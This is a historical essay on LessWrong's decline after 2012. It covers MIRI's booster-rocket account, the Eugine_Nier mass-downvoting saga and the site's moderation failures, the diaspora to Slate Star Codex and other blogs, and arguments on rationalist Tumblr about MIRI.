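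She described two pressures, company at home and friction on the site, and she might have tolerated either one alone. She was still interested in writing for other people. In the same comment, she suggested a place for one-paragraph posts on any subject the author wanted to discuss with rationalists, where authors would have some control over who could reply. A forum with lower barriers might have kept her, even with roommates to talk to.

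Karnofsky's discussions with MIRI also moved from the forum to in-person conversation. In June 2012 Yudkowsky answered his criticisms in a LessWrong post that members voted up to a score of 96, Yudkowsky's second-highest of the year. Sixteen months later the two men argued in person. Karnofsky opened the meeting by saying that he often discussed MIRI's strategy with Amodei and Steinhardt, usually to call it bad, but that "I don't really know what you guys are doing or why". Hundreds of people could have followed that exchange on the forum. The participants did publish a transcript of this meeting, but people don't transcribe informal conversations such as those at dinner parties.

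This hurt people outside the Bay Area most. Even local groups elsewhere had stopped using the site to organise. Vaniver, who lived in Austin, Texas, noticed that the map on LessWrong's front page listed a meetup in Brussels among the five nearest to him. The Austin group relied on an email list because many of its members no longer checked LessWrong regularly.

### The booster rocket

Vaniver compared LessWrong to a booster rocket, built to lift its payload and then fall away, and described its decline as something going "horribly right". MIRI now had a strong funding base and as much publicity as it wanted, so Yudkowsky could do research with a team instead of writing to attract support. Vaniver applied the same idea to readers, who at some point have to stop reading about personal growth and start working on it.

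The account fits Yudkowsky's purposes, since he had hoped from the start that the site would bring money and skilled work to his institute. He also used the forum to raise funds, with posts about a $100,000 challenge grant in December 2009 and February 2010, and then for Muehlhauser's work in 2011. MIRI reported that 2012 had been its most successful year of fundraising so far, and it changed course within months, which is the order of events the metaphor implies.

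It is less clear how much LessWrong contributed to MIRI's progress. In the same newsletter, MIRI credited its progress in outreach and education mostly to the Singularity Summit and CFAR. MIRI also had less money in 2013 than the booster metaphor suggests. That April it described itself as "somewhat funding limited" in hiring researchers. Even in December 2015, Vaniver was citing MIRI's winter fundraiser as an example of news the community needed a shared channel for. And while a booster is discarded after use, Yudkowsky had wanted the site to outlive his involvement. He had planned to hand his last editorial job, promoting posts to the front page, to other editors so that the community could carry on without him.

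The rival view is that LessWrong depended on one or two exceptional writers and failed when they left. The former top-ten contributor thought that the best early authors, including Alexander and Alicorn, had joined mostly because of the quality of Yudkowsky's posts. Yudkowsky had attracted a following on Overcoming Bias before readers could post freely, and Alexander later drew many readers to a blog where only he could post. Another commenter on *LessWrong 2.0* did not expect any redesign to revive the site without a charismatic leader willing to write for it. The new venues had the same weakness. A third commenter pointed out that the community around Alexander's blog would soon scatter if a car hit him.

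In its simplest form, this view doesn't fit the dates. LessWrong's traffic more than doubled between January 2010 and April 2011, although Yudkowsky posted no essays there for nine of those months. He returned in the autumn of 2012 with twenty posts in three months, but this did not reverse the decline in pageviews that had begun early that year. The steepest loss of active members started in 2015, more than a year after he and Alexander had moved their essays elsewhere.

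Yudkowsky's novel was bringing readers to LessWrong throughout 2010, so the site may have depended on his writing even when he published it elsewhere. A forum can also keep going for a while with the people its best authors attracted. New writers kept arriving through 2014, but the site's most admired members were no longer there to answer them, and over time that gave them less reason to stay.

The booster account and the dependence account differ on whether anyone still needed what the founding authors had been doing on LessWrong when they left. The best test would be a year-by-year record of where MIRI's new donors and researchers had first heard of it. If as many able people kept arriving after 2013 through books, universities and the press, LessWrong had served its purpose for MIRI. If people stopped arriving through LessWrong and nothing replaced it, MIRI had lost a source of recruits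 that it still needed. MIRI asked its larger donors roughly the right question in a 2013 survey, but a single year cannot show a change.

Before publishing his proposal, Vaniver asked many of the prominent authors who had left about a coordinated return. Everyone who replied was unhappy that LessWrong had faded and interested in returning as a group, and several had material they thought they could get ready. People who had simply outgrown the site would probably not have answered this way. But those who no longer cared may not have replied, and it is easy to express interest in a return that depends on everyone else. Yudkowsky's first post after the proposal was the reworked essay of the following July.

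## Mass downvoting and the failure of moderation

Members who stayed after 2013 inherited a forum that relied on votes to keep order, as Yudkowsky had wanted. In *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism*, an essay from the site's first months, he recalled seeing rationalist communities die because they trusted their moderators too little. LessWrong used karma instead, so he told readers to trust themselves. He bet that when they wanted to downvote a comment that seemed poor but hesitated for fear of looking like censors, the comment deserved the downvote nine times in ten.

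Eugine_Nier, a prolific right-wing commenter, downvoted his opponents' comments by the hundred, whatever the comments were about. A moderator banned him in July 2014, but accounts that moderators believed to be his kept appearing for at least two more years.

### Politics on the site

One commenter on *LessWrong 2.0* recalled how the custom against discussing contemporary politics broke down. At first hardly anyone discussed politics. Then people began raising their favourite subjects, including feminism, seduction techniques, supposed inborn differences between races, and neoreaction, a movement that rejects democracy and equality. The debates were lively until Eugine_Nier began downvoting everyone who disagreed with him, after which each one turned into a quarrel about downvoting. Most people gave up arguing with the neoreactionaries, and political discussion eventually disappeared again.

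This is one person's memory, and the commenter did not insist on it. But enforcing the custom by vote did have this kind of weakness. Another commenter in the same thread preferred voting to a fixed rule because anyone could vote down a political discussion that didn't belong. A partisan with thousands of votes could therefore punish people much more for expressing some opinions than others. People who took the feminist side in a discussion about gender seemed especially likely to be attacked.

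### What a downvote cost

The only restraint on downvoting was a cap of four times the voter's karma, which dated from April 2009. *Zero-based karma coming through* (Yudkowsky, 2009) announced that members could no longer vote for their own comments, and a developer added in the comments that they could no longer cast more downvotes than they had karma. This was meant to stop a vandal from registering an account and downvoting everything. Some members unexpectedly ran out of downvotes, so the developers raised the cap to four times karma. Upvotes had no cap, and one reader pointed out that a vandal could register several accounts, have them upvote one another, and use the karma to downvote everyone else. The same reader asked, "Are we just chasing ghosts?", and another replied that for the moment they were.

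Someone who earned only ten karma points a month could cast 480 downvotes after a year. One member put Eugine_Nier's karma at more than 9,000, which allowed over 36,000 downvotes.

It took far fewer downvotes to wipe out a newcomer's karma. Suppose a newcomer has written 30 comments and two essays in Main, each one vote above zero. The comments are worth 30 points and the essays, at ten points a vote, another 20, for a total of 50. If one person downvotes everything, the newcomer drops to zero, too low to post in either section or to downvote in return. This takes 32 downvotes, which anyone with 8 points of karma could cast.

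Votes were anonymous, so a mass-downvoted newcomer could easily conclude that the whole community disliked them. Early downvotes may also have attracted more. One target noticed that comments Eugine_Nier downvoted early tended to end up with lower scores than similar ones he downvoted later.

### From bug report to ban

*Prevent retributive serial downvoting* (Happy Camel, 2012), a report filed under a pseudonym on the site's bug tracker that November, described how an attacker could pick someone they disliked, downvote everything that person had ever posted, then make a new account and repeat. The following June somebody asked Yudkowsky how to handle it. The reply, evidently his, was to hide the downvote buttons once a voter had taken ten points from the same person in a day. It suggested a possible exception for well-established voters whose target had less than 70 per cent upvotes, since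 "there are such things as trolls". Happy Camel objected that an attacker had been holding Happy Camel's own figure below 68 per cent. The exception would have left the worst-hit targets unprotected. The tracker listed the problem as low priority, and nobody built a remedy.

In March 2014 a member called Jiro reported that 99 of their last 100 comments had received a downvote. If 100 downvotes had been spread at random across those comments, about 37 comments (100 × 0.99^100) would have received none. One person was clearly going through Jiro's comments and downvoting them. The rate was only about ten a day, so Yudkowsky's limit would barely have slowed it. By early April Jiro had gone from 605 points to 515.

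Jiro asked Trike Apps, which ran the software, to investigate. On 6 June a Trike developer named Jack wrote to Kaj Sotala, the member who later supplied the site's traffic data. Sotala published the message in *[meta] Policy for dealing with users suspected/guilty of mass-downvote harassment?* with the names removed. One account had downvoted more than half of Jiro's comments, while the next most frequent downvoter had given him a net 15 downvotes. Jack said that Trike could look this up very easily, but that the moderators should decide what to do about it.

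Yudkowsky had already asked someone to search for mass downvoters, and they had found nothing. He wondered whether the copy of the database they were working from was incomplete. Sotala now knew who was responsible but didn't think he had the authority to act. He had become a moderator when somebody gave the ten members with the most karma moderator powers so they could delete spam.

While he was consulting the membership, a newcomer called Ander posted *Downvote stalkers*. Ander had seen the charts of LessWrong's decline, hoped they were wrong, and started writing an article to help. Then Ander logged in and found about half their karma gone and a downvote on apparently every comment. The most likely provocation was a remark that headlines routinely reported evidence of global warming.

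On 3 July Kaj_Sotala announced a permanent ban in *[moderator action] Eugine_Nier is now banned for mass downvote harassment*. Eugine_Nier had targeted Ander, and Trike's reports had shown that he was also by far the biggest downvoter of six other members who had complained. He had downvoted one person 26 times as often as anyone else had. When asked why, he said that karma was failing to keep out weak material and that he was "weeding" out users who weren't rational enough. The closest written rule was about following people around with insulting comments, but Kaj_Sotala argued that downvoting people in this way was also harassment.

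Some cases were harder. MugaSofer had fallen from more than 1,200 points to −80 in a few days in May 2013. The reports showed a balance of 1,625 downvotes from a different person, who apologised and received only a warning. Another member's ten biggest downvoters had balances of 150, 74, 55, 36 and so on down to 17. That could have meant one or two stalkers or many readers who disliked the comments, and Kaj_Sotala took no action.

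Several members, including at least one target of the downvoting, thought Sotala had chosen the wrong penalty. Many valued Eugine_Nier's comments, and the ban stopped him from commenting but not from voting. His targets' scores kept dropping. On 24 July, Sotala finally reported that banned accounts could no longer vote.

The damage was also hard to undo. Jack offered to run a script that would upvote everything Eugine_Nier had downvoted. ialdabaoth, one of the targets, calculated how this would affect a member with 1,600 comments.

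| | Upvotes | Downvotes | Karma | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 2,400 | 400 | 2,000 | 86% |
| After one downvote on every comment | 2,400 | 2,000 | 400 | 55% |
| After the script's upvotes | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 67% |

The points would come back but the percentage would not, and ialdabaoth cared more about the percentage because they used it to check for systematic flaws in their own reasoning. A proper repair required cancelling the votes. In the spring of 2016, a member commenting on *moderator action*, a notice of another ban, was still asking whether anyone would ever be able to do that.

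### New names

Late in 2014 a member posted *PSA Eugine Nier evading ban*, which named Azathoth123 as Nier's new account. Four or five people had apparently suspected the same thing independently. Others disliked the public accusation, but the poster replied that LessWrong had no proper system for reporting anyone and that it was hard even to find out who the moderators were.

The moderator Viliam_Bur explained in the replies that his only tool was a button marked "Ban user". He could ban the account on suspicion, or he could email the site's administrators for evidence and "wait literally forever". A colleague who couldn't find the button tried to take away the account's karma, which Jack had described in June as an easy fix, but the software rejected the attempt because karma awards had to be greater than zero. The colleague eventually found the right page and banned the account.

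NancyLebovitz took over as moderator in January 2015. That December she banned the account VoiceOfRa, which many members believed belonged to the same man, after Trike's records showed that it had cast more than 800 downvotes against three people. She suggested limiting everyone to five downvotes a week on anything more than a month old. Members replied that people should read and vote on old posts, which were some of the best things on the site.

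The accounts The_Lion, The_Lion2 and Old_Gold followed in the first months of 2016. Moderators stopped writing a separate post for each ban and announced bans in the weekly open thread instead. Readers noticed that some later names, such as Crownless_Prince, came from G. K. Chesterton's poem *Lepanto*. Identifying him from such names was guesswork, though the voting pattern usually supported it.

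By that summer the attacks no longer looked like the work of one man voting by hand. *Do you want to be like Kuro5hin*, named after another discussion site that had decayed, describes how its writer replied to a post by a member called Elo and returned to find four comments at −10 each. The writer's karma, built up over years, had fallen to −15. Commenters blamed automated sockpuppets, extra accounts that one person runs under different names, as the reader had described in 2009. On 1 December Vaniver switched off downvoting altogether because administrators still couldn't see who was voting on comments (*Downvotes temporarily disabled*, 2016). He thought Eugine_Nier might have twenty accounts ready even if voting required 1,000 points.

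### Why nobody fixed it

Most of the proposed remedies were simple. Members wanted a daily limit, a higher karma threshold for voting, or a monthly report listing anyone who had downvoted the same person 100 times. The report would have taken only a short query on an ordinary database, but LessWrong had inherited Reddit's design, which stored nearly everything as pairs of labels and values in a few very large tables. This design suited Reddit, which had grown so large that altering a conventional table was very slow, but it made even simple queries awkward to write. Editing the data directly was also unsafe. A developer had explained in 2009 that the site kept a second copy of its data in memory, so changes had to go through the program or the two copies would no longer match.

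The site's code was also hard to work with. A volunteer who commented on *Downvotes temporarily disabled* had spent hours trying to store one extra number for each user and still had not worked out how all the parts connected. Functions took five or seven arguments with names one to three letters long, and getting the site to run on a home computer was a large job. Another commenter observed that nobody with a stake in the site had direct access to its database.

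MIRI owned LessWrong, Yudkowsky expected a say in changes to the code, Trike held the data, and volunteer moderators dealt with the complaints. One of the developers who rebuilt the site in 2017 estimated that a feature he could now add in an afternoon would previously have required three weeks of collecting permissions and hiring a contractor who first had to learn the old code. Although Vaniver had MIRI's support, only one of the three changes he wanted was running in the summer of 2016.

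### Did it drive people away?

Some people wrote less. One target told Kaj_Sotala that seeing their karma fall had made them visit less and post much less. They weren't sure the downvotes were the whole reason, because people had begun complaining about the quality of posts at about the same time. Another target was more than 80 per cent confident that the attacks had driven at least a few people off the site. Ander had heard from several people at meetups who had once posted often, had been mass downvoted, and now commented only on Scott Alexander's blog, but Ander called these stories very weak evidence.

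Daenerys, one of the named targets, had already left for Facebook when Eugine_Nier was banned. She was glad of the ban but doubted she would return, because she preferred the friendlier tone and emotional support there. She thought his manner would have put off women and minorities even if he had never cast a vote.

*How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (2014), a study of other sites, found that people whose comments were voted down went on to write more, and worse. One target of mass downvoting on LessWrong likewise said that losing ten points a day only made him post more to make up for it. But the study looked at readers' ordinary votes on particular comments. A person who loses half their karma overnight for no visible reason is in a different position, and LessWrong also hid comments whose scores fell far enough.

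Mass downvoting can't have started the site's decline. New posts had been falling since 2011 and pageviews since early 2012, whereas the earliest suspected attack that members found was from January 2012. The share of authors who were new to the site stayed nearly constant until 2015, so the attacks of 2012 to 2014 can't have kept out newcomers on a large scale, though that figure would barely reflect people who left after a comment or two.

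Mass downvoting better explains the collapse after 2015. The suspected accounts were multiplying by then, and with fewer regulars voting, a few hostile votes could sink almost anything. Viliam_Bur suspected that the lack of ordinary votes was the real problem. If so, the attacks benefited from the decline at least as much as they caused it. A commenter on *Do you want to be like Kuro5hin* thought that mass downvoting was a cause but not the only one, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

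The long delay may also have done some harm. In a comment on *Downvote stalkers*, one member said they had posted nothing for well over a month, largely because Yudkowsky clearly no longer cared about LessWrong and seemed to write more on Facebook. They had little hope left for the site and were looking forward to a similar forum for effective altruists, which was supposed to open very soon.

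## The move to personal blogs

Bloggers chose their own subjects, decided who could comment and answered to no moderator. They also did not have to wait for anyone to repair LessWrong's voting system. In a June 2015 LessWrong thread, *Lesswrong, Effective Altruism Forum and Slate Star Codex*, one participant noticed that people were leaving for "places where people own their particular space", such as blogs and Tumblr pages, rather than for a newer group site.

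Writing on a blog was also less daunting. John Maxwell, a long-standing member, said in that thread that he would start a LessWrong post excitedly, then think of a likely criticism a few paragraphs in. Within an hour he would have thought of so many that he saved the draft and never reopened it. He partly blamed the site's design, which kept downvoted posts in the Discussion list, whereas Reddit moves them out of sight. Members also tended to upvote a good post rather than praise it in a comment, and he thought upvotes were less encouraging. A blogger could post a rough idea, and people would ignore it if it was bad. Another member said their standard for LessWrong posts had risen above the one they set for their own blog, and "beyond justifiable effort".

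But the criticism that put writers off was useful to readers. One participant replied that many LessWrong posts, including the Sequences, had really good criticisms in their comments. This person thought posts on Scott Alexander's blog had them too, but that Alexander usually ignored them. An author on LessWrong could also ignore criticism, but the votes would show who other members thought was right.

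LessWrong's stated subject was "refining the art of human rationality". According to one commenter, making progress on it was difficult and fairly dry, and people enjoyed writing about other things. The most obvious of these was politics, which LessWrong's custom discouraged members from discussing. Members kept a *List of blogs from the diaspora and rationalist movement*, last updated on a large scale in May 2017, with separate headings for social justice and left-wing politics and for reaction and right-wing politics.

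Blogs were easier for outsiders to share, as Vaniver had suspected in Alexander's case. LessWrong was known for Roko's basilisk, a member's 2010 argument that a future superintelligence might punish people who knew it was possible but did not help build it. Of the 2016 survey respondents who said where they had read the argument, only a fifth named the original post, and nearly as many named RationalWiki, a sceptics' encyclopedia. One participant in the 2015 thread also complained that polyamory and cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, had become part of the community's identity.

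When anyone can join a community, its least reputable members can end up representing everyone in it. Writing on a separate site reduced this problem but did not remove it. In *Rat Traps* (2024), an essay about rationalist writing as a genre, Sheon Han recalled discovering the blogs in 2015 and finding them stimulating, but added that admitting to reading them can still feel like a social misstep among liberals.

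### Slate Star Codex

Alexander's first post, *You're probably wondering why I've called you here today*, appeared on 12 February 2013, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Scott Alexander*. He was a psychiatrist who wrote about medicine, politics, philosophy and whatever he had been reading.

Accounts of why Scott Alexander left LessWrong are partly hearsay. One participant in a 2015 thread had heard from people in the Bay Area that he and Yudkowsky both disliked having every post criticised in detail, but the participant could not remember either man saying so. Other members thought Alexander wanted to write about politics, and his published essays support this. Editors of the LessWrong Wiki singled out two on neoreaction, one summarising its followers' beliefs and the other rebutting them.

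In *I Can Tolerate Anything Except the Outgroup*, Alexander argued that people who consider themselves tolerant are often kind only to groups they never had a quarrel with, and hostile to neighbours with different politics. Han thought the essay's political insights were familiar, but that the way Alexander put them made readers notice them again.

The blog soon reached people who were unlikely to read a forum about reasoning. In 2015 the administrator of the Effective Altruism Forum reported that Alexander's articles were getting thousands of shares and that the *New Statesman*, a British political magazine, had republished his work. Ezra Klein, the journalist who co-founded the news site Vox, listed Slate Star Codex among the top blogs.

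Alexander set the rules for comments himself. His 2014 policy required a comment to pass two of three tests taken from a piece of Victorian verse: is it true, is it necessary, and is it kind? An unkind comment was therefore acceptable only if it was both true and necessary. *The Comment Policy Is “Victorian Sufi Buddha Lite”* quotes the policy and proposes it for another forum. Alexander kept the rule for his next blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *Comments / Register Of Bans*.

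Alexander moderated his blog through what he called a "Reign of Terror", banning people at his own discretion. Unlike LessWrong's moderators, he needed nobody's permission to act. A commenter on *New moderation tools and moderation guidelines*, a later LessWrong thread, pointed out that he still kept a public register of bans and marked each warning in red where the offence had occurred.

Slate Star Codex also had no voting system for anyone to abuse. In *OT50* (2016), Alexander wrote that he did not plan to add Reddit-style voting because most people had told him they did not want it. One participant in the 2015 thread had received 29 points and no downvotes on LessWrong in the past month, which they attributed to now posting their controversial opinions on Alexander's blog instead. They thought the lack of votes was also why his posts drew so many comments.

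### What a comment section could do

To replace LessWrong, Slate Star Codex would have needed to let readers answer a remark with a full post that everyone would see. Alexander's account of LessWrong's achievements, in his fifth-anniversary post on the blog, includes several that came about this way. In December 2009 Allan Crossman developed a comment by Yudkowsky into a post called *Parapsychology: The Control Group for Science*. Crossman argued that if psychic powers do not exist, the rate at which apparently sound experiments detect them shows how often the same methods produce false results elsewhere. Nancy Lebovitz wrote about the unreliability of medical studies, and Gwern Branwen and Luke Muehlhauser developed the subject further. Alexander used another member's comments to help work out the idea of a "Schelling fence", a line people agree to hold because any line further on would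 be harder to defend.

Only Alexander could post on Slate Star Codex. A resident of a shared house of rationalists and effective altruists in Berkeley opened the 2015 thread by worrying that anyone who might have become a good blogger now had a reason to comment on Alexander's ideas and less reason to develop their own. Someone replied that LessWrong had always revolved around one person, first Yudkowsky, then Alexander, then Muehlhauser. That is roughly true, but Alexander and Muehlhauser could succeed Yudkowsky only because they could post on LessWrong.

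*Your Review* (2025), an anonymous reader's entry in Astral Codex Ten's review contest, draws on about 1.8 million comments from 2,460 posts on that blog and its predecessor, Slate Star Codex. The number of comments per post rose sharply in 2014 and 2015, peaked in April 2016 and then settled at around 400 to 600 for three years. LessWrong's steep loss of active members began in 2015, so the timing is consistent with conversation moving from one site to the other, although nobody has traced individual commenters between them.

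Commenters also replied to one another, and the share of comments that received no reply was lowest in 2016. A typical comment was around 110 words long, and comments were longest in 2017. The three most prolific commenters, one of whom was Alexander, wrote only about 2.4 per cent of the comments. The study combined measures of depth, politeness, complexity and willingness to discuss sensitive subjects into a single score, which was highest from 2016 to 2018.

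The score is a rough guide to quality. The search for sensitive words beginning with "trans" also counted "transport", and the highest-scoring comment looked unremarkable to the test's designer. The peak of April 2016 may also owe more to how often Alexander posted than to how much readers commented. He was travelling and published less that month than in any other, and in May he moved from one open thread a fortnight to two a week. If readers wrote 12,000 comments a month however much he posted, twelve posts would average 1,000 comments each and twenty would average 600, without any loss of interest. The study favours an explanation of this kind, together with the arrival of Donald Trump as a subject that crowded out the others.

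The size of the comment threads was itself a problem. A thread of 600 comments at 110 words each is 66,000 words, about the length of a short novel, and without votes readers had no quick way to find the best comments. One commenter quoted in the study gave up because it was so hard to get noticed or to keep up. They had adored the earlier comment section as "an epistemic little league", where amateurs could practise. LessWrong's Discussion section had once served the same purpose, but successful beginners there could move up to Main.

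In February 2016 Alexander asked his blog's readers to take arguments about the culture war (disputes over subjects such as gender and race) to a single thread on r/slatestarcodex, the blog's Reddit forum. Some of their most heated discussions were then held under Reddit's voting system, which they had rejected for the blog's own comments.

### The other blogs

Nate Soares wrote the blog *Minding Our Way*. In 2015 he succeeded Muehlhauser as head of MIRI, which owned LessWrong. He posted once or twice a week and built his essays into series, as Yudkowsky had. One series, *Replacing Guilt*, was about how to work hard on important problems without relying on guilt for motivation. A participant in the 2015 thread thought these posts were much closer to LessWrong's original subject than anything on Slate Star Codex, and another wanted to ask Soares to copy them to LessWrong. But in the 2016 survey,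 more than half of those who answered the question about his blog had never heard of it.

Ozy Frantz's *Thing of Things* had a larger following, with 363 regular readers in that survey, more than LessWrong had. Frantz wrote about gender, mental illness and effective altruism, and the list of blogs puts *Thing of Things* under social justice and left-wing politics. On a personal blog, Frantz decided who could take part, and nobody could mass downvote people who took the feminist side.

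Other bloggers used the same freedom to write about whatever interested them. Sarah Constantin, a mathematician, wrote *Otium*, on subjects including medical research, machine learning and how to live well. Zvi Mowshowitz, a former professional player of the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, wrote *Don't Worry About the Vase*. In June 2017 he reviewed a Japanese video game, and in September he published *Out to Get You*, an essay about things designed to take as much of a person's time or money as they can. Jacob Falkovich applied statistics to subjects from psychology to dating on *Put A Num On It!*, which the *List of blogs from the diaspora and rationalist movement* describes as a blog of mathematics and pure rationality. The same list includes *The Sideways View*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. *The Unit of Caring* was a popular blog on Tumblr.

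Writers who left LessWrong generally moved to blogs of their own, but in 2016 Gordon Worley started *Map and Territory*, a group publication. A writer with one good essay could reach readers there without first building an audience. It was closer to what LessWrong had offered than a personal blog was, though on a far smaller scale. Its essays included one by Worley, in June 2017, about angst and guilt among effective altruists.

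Han noted that most of these blogs had no institution behind them, yet many of their writers published "as if tenure depended on it". The blogs also had no common editor, and Han later complained of uneven quality and redundancy, including yet another article explaining Bayes' theorem. Readers of a personal blog were less likely than LessWrong's members to tell a writer that an older essay had already made the same point, and some had never seen that essay.

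### Hosting and pay

Starting a blog cost little or nothing. Constantin and Mowshowitz used free addresses on the blog-hosting service WordPress.com, and Alexander's site also ran on WordPress software. *Map and Territory* used Medium, a publishing platform that shows each writer's work to its existing readers. Maxwell had recommended Medium to LessWrong's members in 2015 because it had those readers and no downvotes, though he admitted he had not used it much.

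Earning money from a blog was harder. The best record is *Website Traffic*, a series of half-yearly reports by the pseudonymous independent writer Gwern Branwen. Branwen had run a personal site since 2010, well before most of the others left LessWrong, and used the forum to announce new essays. The site covered stimulants, memory techniques, statistics and online drug markets. One page about the Silk Road, one of those markets, received nearly half of the site's pageviews in the first half of 2013.

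That year Branwen's contract work ran out, and the target was to earn $300 a month from other sources. Google's advertisements earned about $260 in 80 days. Commission on Amazon links came to $47 in one quarter and $130 in the next. An essay that reached the front page of Hacker News, a link-sharing site for programmers, brought in $408 from 14 PayPal donations and $189 from four bitcoin donations. Then a reader offered the full $300 a month in return for a banner.

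Regular donations eventually replaced these improvised sources. Branwen first used Gratipay, which worked well until financial regulations forced it to change in 2015. He then used Patreon, where supporters pledge a sum each month, and donations there soon met the $300 target on their own.

| Half-year | Newsletter subscribers | Patreon income per month | Referrals from LessWrong | Referrals from Slate Star Codex |
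|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | 456 | not yet in use | 4,583 | 2,327 |
| Late 2015 | 857 | about $300 | 3,035 | 3,166 |
| Late 2016 | 1,212 | $310 | outside the top ten | outside the top ten |
| Late 2017 | 1,786 | $700 | 1,547 | 5,906 |

By late 2017, Alexander's blog was sending Branwen nearly four times as many readers as LessWrong was. Hacker News sent far more than either, with over 26,000. A writer with Branwen's range of subjects could find most of an audience outside the community. These referral counts are too low, because from 2014 some sites stopped passing on where their visitors had come from.

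Branwen started the newsletter in 2014, with 300 subscribers, to collect links and writing published elsewhere. He sent it through MailChimp, a commercial mailing service. When the list passed 2,000 people in 2018, MailChimp disabled the account and asked for $30 a month. The newsletter moved to TinyLetter, a simpler service from the same company, and outgrew it in 2020 at 5,000 subscribers.

Rationalist writing later moved to Substack, which combines a blog, a mailing list and paid subscriptions. Substack opened only in 2017, so writers who left LessWrong between 2013 and 2016 could not have moved straight there. Before then, bloggers had to combine WordPress, Medium, Patreon and email newsletters themselves. Scott Alexander relied on Patreon and advertising, and later estimated that he lost a five-figure sum from them when he took his blog offline in 2020. He resumed blogging on Substack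 in January 2021.

### Attempts to tie the blogs together

Readers had to find all this writing. One person in the 2015 thread, who had been reading since Overcoming Bias, wrote, "This diaspora makes me feel left behind". They had no time for the socialising needed to learn where people were now posting.

One member replied that they had started a *LessWrong Digest* in March, with highlights from the blogs of people who now posted elsewhere. It ran for a few weeks, lapsed in April when its editor was indisposed, and was still dormant in June, when the editor promised to restart it that night. The digest did not cover Tumblr, so another member offered to help and mentioned the Rationalist Masterlist, a directory of most of the rationalists writing there, but warned that very little on Tumblr was worth reading for the amount people posted. Readers could use the Masterlist to find people to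 follow, but they still had to sort through everything those people wrote.

Another participant wanted LessWrong to add a links section like Hacker News, where people submit their own blog posts for others to discuss. The participant argued that LessWrong already had readers, whereas a new subreddit would struggle to attract its first ones. Somebody created a subreddit anyway, r/RationalistDiaspora, and announced it in the thread. It had the predicted difficulty, since people had little reason to visit until others were already talking there.

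Maxwell's more ambitious idea was a "Journal of Effective Altruism", whose editor would read every blog in the movement and keep a running list of the best writing. He thought the job would be part-time at most, and ideally done by someone widely trusted. The closest thing to appear was the *Bi-Weekly Rational Feed*, a digest of links that a member now called sapphire was posting on LessWrong by June 2017. One edition from that month took about eleven minutes to read and drew one comment.

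A digest could save readers some searching, but it could not give them a shared discussion, because they might choose different essays from the list and each essay had its own comment section. By 2017 members could also post links on LessWrong to writing elsewhere, but this did not create a shared discussion either. Between 19 and 21 June they linked to new essays on *Otium*, *Put A Num On It!* and *Map and Territory*. The three links received four comments in total on LessWrong, while that week's open thread received 200. Readers could respond to an essay on the blog itself, where the author was more likely to reply.

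## Rationalist Tumblr

Unlike commenters on Slate Star Codex, Tumblr users could answer a post with one on their own blogs, for their own followers. This restored part of what LessWrong had offered, though users couldn't count on the rest of the community seeing the answer.

Rationalist Tumblr consisted of people who knew LessWrong or its offshoots and followed one another's accounts. It had no founder, front page or moderators. Alexander called it the "tiny Tumblr rationalist community" in an essay that the New Statesman reprinted in January 2015. By spring 2016, nearly as many survey respondents were active there as on LessWrong, and Namespace, who ran the survey, expected Tumblr to have a large lead within a year. The 2017 survey was too small to show whether that happened.

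Alexander kept a second, more casual blog on Tumblr called Slate Star Scratchpad, and Ozy Frantz also had an account. The Unit of Caring had 281 regular readers in the 2016 survey, more than LessWrong had, although 775 respondents had never heard of it. nostalgebraist wrote criticism and serial fiction, and Argumate posted many jokes and arguments. su3su2u1 was a hostile outsider who read the rationalists closely. The Rationalist Masterlist left out both Alexander and The Unit of Caring.

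One reader told LessWrong's members that Tumblr had been much more approachable for newcomers than LessWrong. People could post something short and emotional there with little effort. The reader could also watch others apply rationalist ideas to their own lives, more or less as it happened, and learned better from them than from the wise teachers in Yudkowsky's fiction. Readers could also send bloggers questions, anonymously if they liked, and those answered on The Unit of Caring included some about ethics, charity and readers' own lives.

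The published summary of the 2016 survey gives the number of people active on Tumblr but not their sex or politics, so a comparison with LessWrong has to rely on what they wrote about. Despite LessWrong's old custom against discussing politics, rationalists on Tumblr constantly argued about feminism and gender, often with people who had no connection to LessWrong.

### How reblogging works

Tumblr users normally replied to a post by reblogging it, which showed their own followers a copy of the whole post with the reply underneath. As Alexander explained in the New Statesman essay, anyone who wanted to call a stranger an idiot had to show the stranger's post to all their own friends.

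Arguments on Tumblr therefore branched. Suppose three people reblog a post with different answers, and two more people reply to each of those. There are now ten versions of the post (1 + 3 + 6), each containing the words of at most three people. If the original writer answers one version, people following the other branches may never see the answer. On LessWrong, all ten contributions would have appeared on a single page, with scores showing which ones readers thought best.

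Each reblog was a separate copy, so correcting the original post did not change existing reblogs. To find a good answer months later, a reader had to remember who gave it and search that person's blog.

Alexander thought this design spread anger especially well. He imagined a feud between fans of *Doctor Who* and people who share pictures of kittens. A fan insults the kitten people, and one of them reblogs the insult with a furious reply. Her followers, who mostly like kittens too, add their own replies, and soon they have all seen the insult repeatedly. The furious replies then reach the *Doctor Who* fans, who feel attacked and start the cycle again. In his view, the rationalists had attracted an even smaller group of people who hated them, and the two groups kept reblogging each other.

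Alexander was describing quarrels he took part in, and he had no data on how often they happened. But the mechanism he described doesn't depend on who is right. It also had one advantage over LessWrong, because a critic of MIRI on Tumblr could reach people who would never have opened the forum, and MIRI's supporters could not vote the criticism out of sight.

### The argument about MIRI

The clearest record of such an argument is the Slate Star Codex post *Tumblr on MIRI* (2014), in which Alexander set out an exchange round by round. It began when su3su2u1 complained that most of the effective altruists they knew gave money to MIRI, and called MIRI "primarily a fanfic and blog-post producing organization". The fan fiction was Yudkowsky's novel based on *Harry Potter*.

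Alexander, who had done odd jobs for MIRI some years earlier, replied that MIRI had helped turn an idea regarded as crackpottery into one that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk took seriously. It had also published papers and held seven research workshops, and its supporters had spread through the technology industry. One of them, Shane Legg, had received a MIRI grant for his early work and had helped persuade Google to set up an AI ethics board. Alexander admitted that he was taking some of this on faith, since Legg and the others might have done the same without ever hearing of MIRI.

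su3su2u1 answered that publicity and fundraising were not research. BlackLight Power, whose founder claimed to get energy from water, had raised nearly $100 million. On MIRI's own website su3su2u1 counted six peer-reviewed papers and thirteen conference presentations in the institute's whole history, and thought most physics students published that much on their own in about half the time. Hardly anyone cited MIRI's work except MIRI itself and the Future of Humanity Institute.

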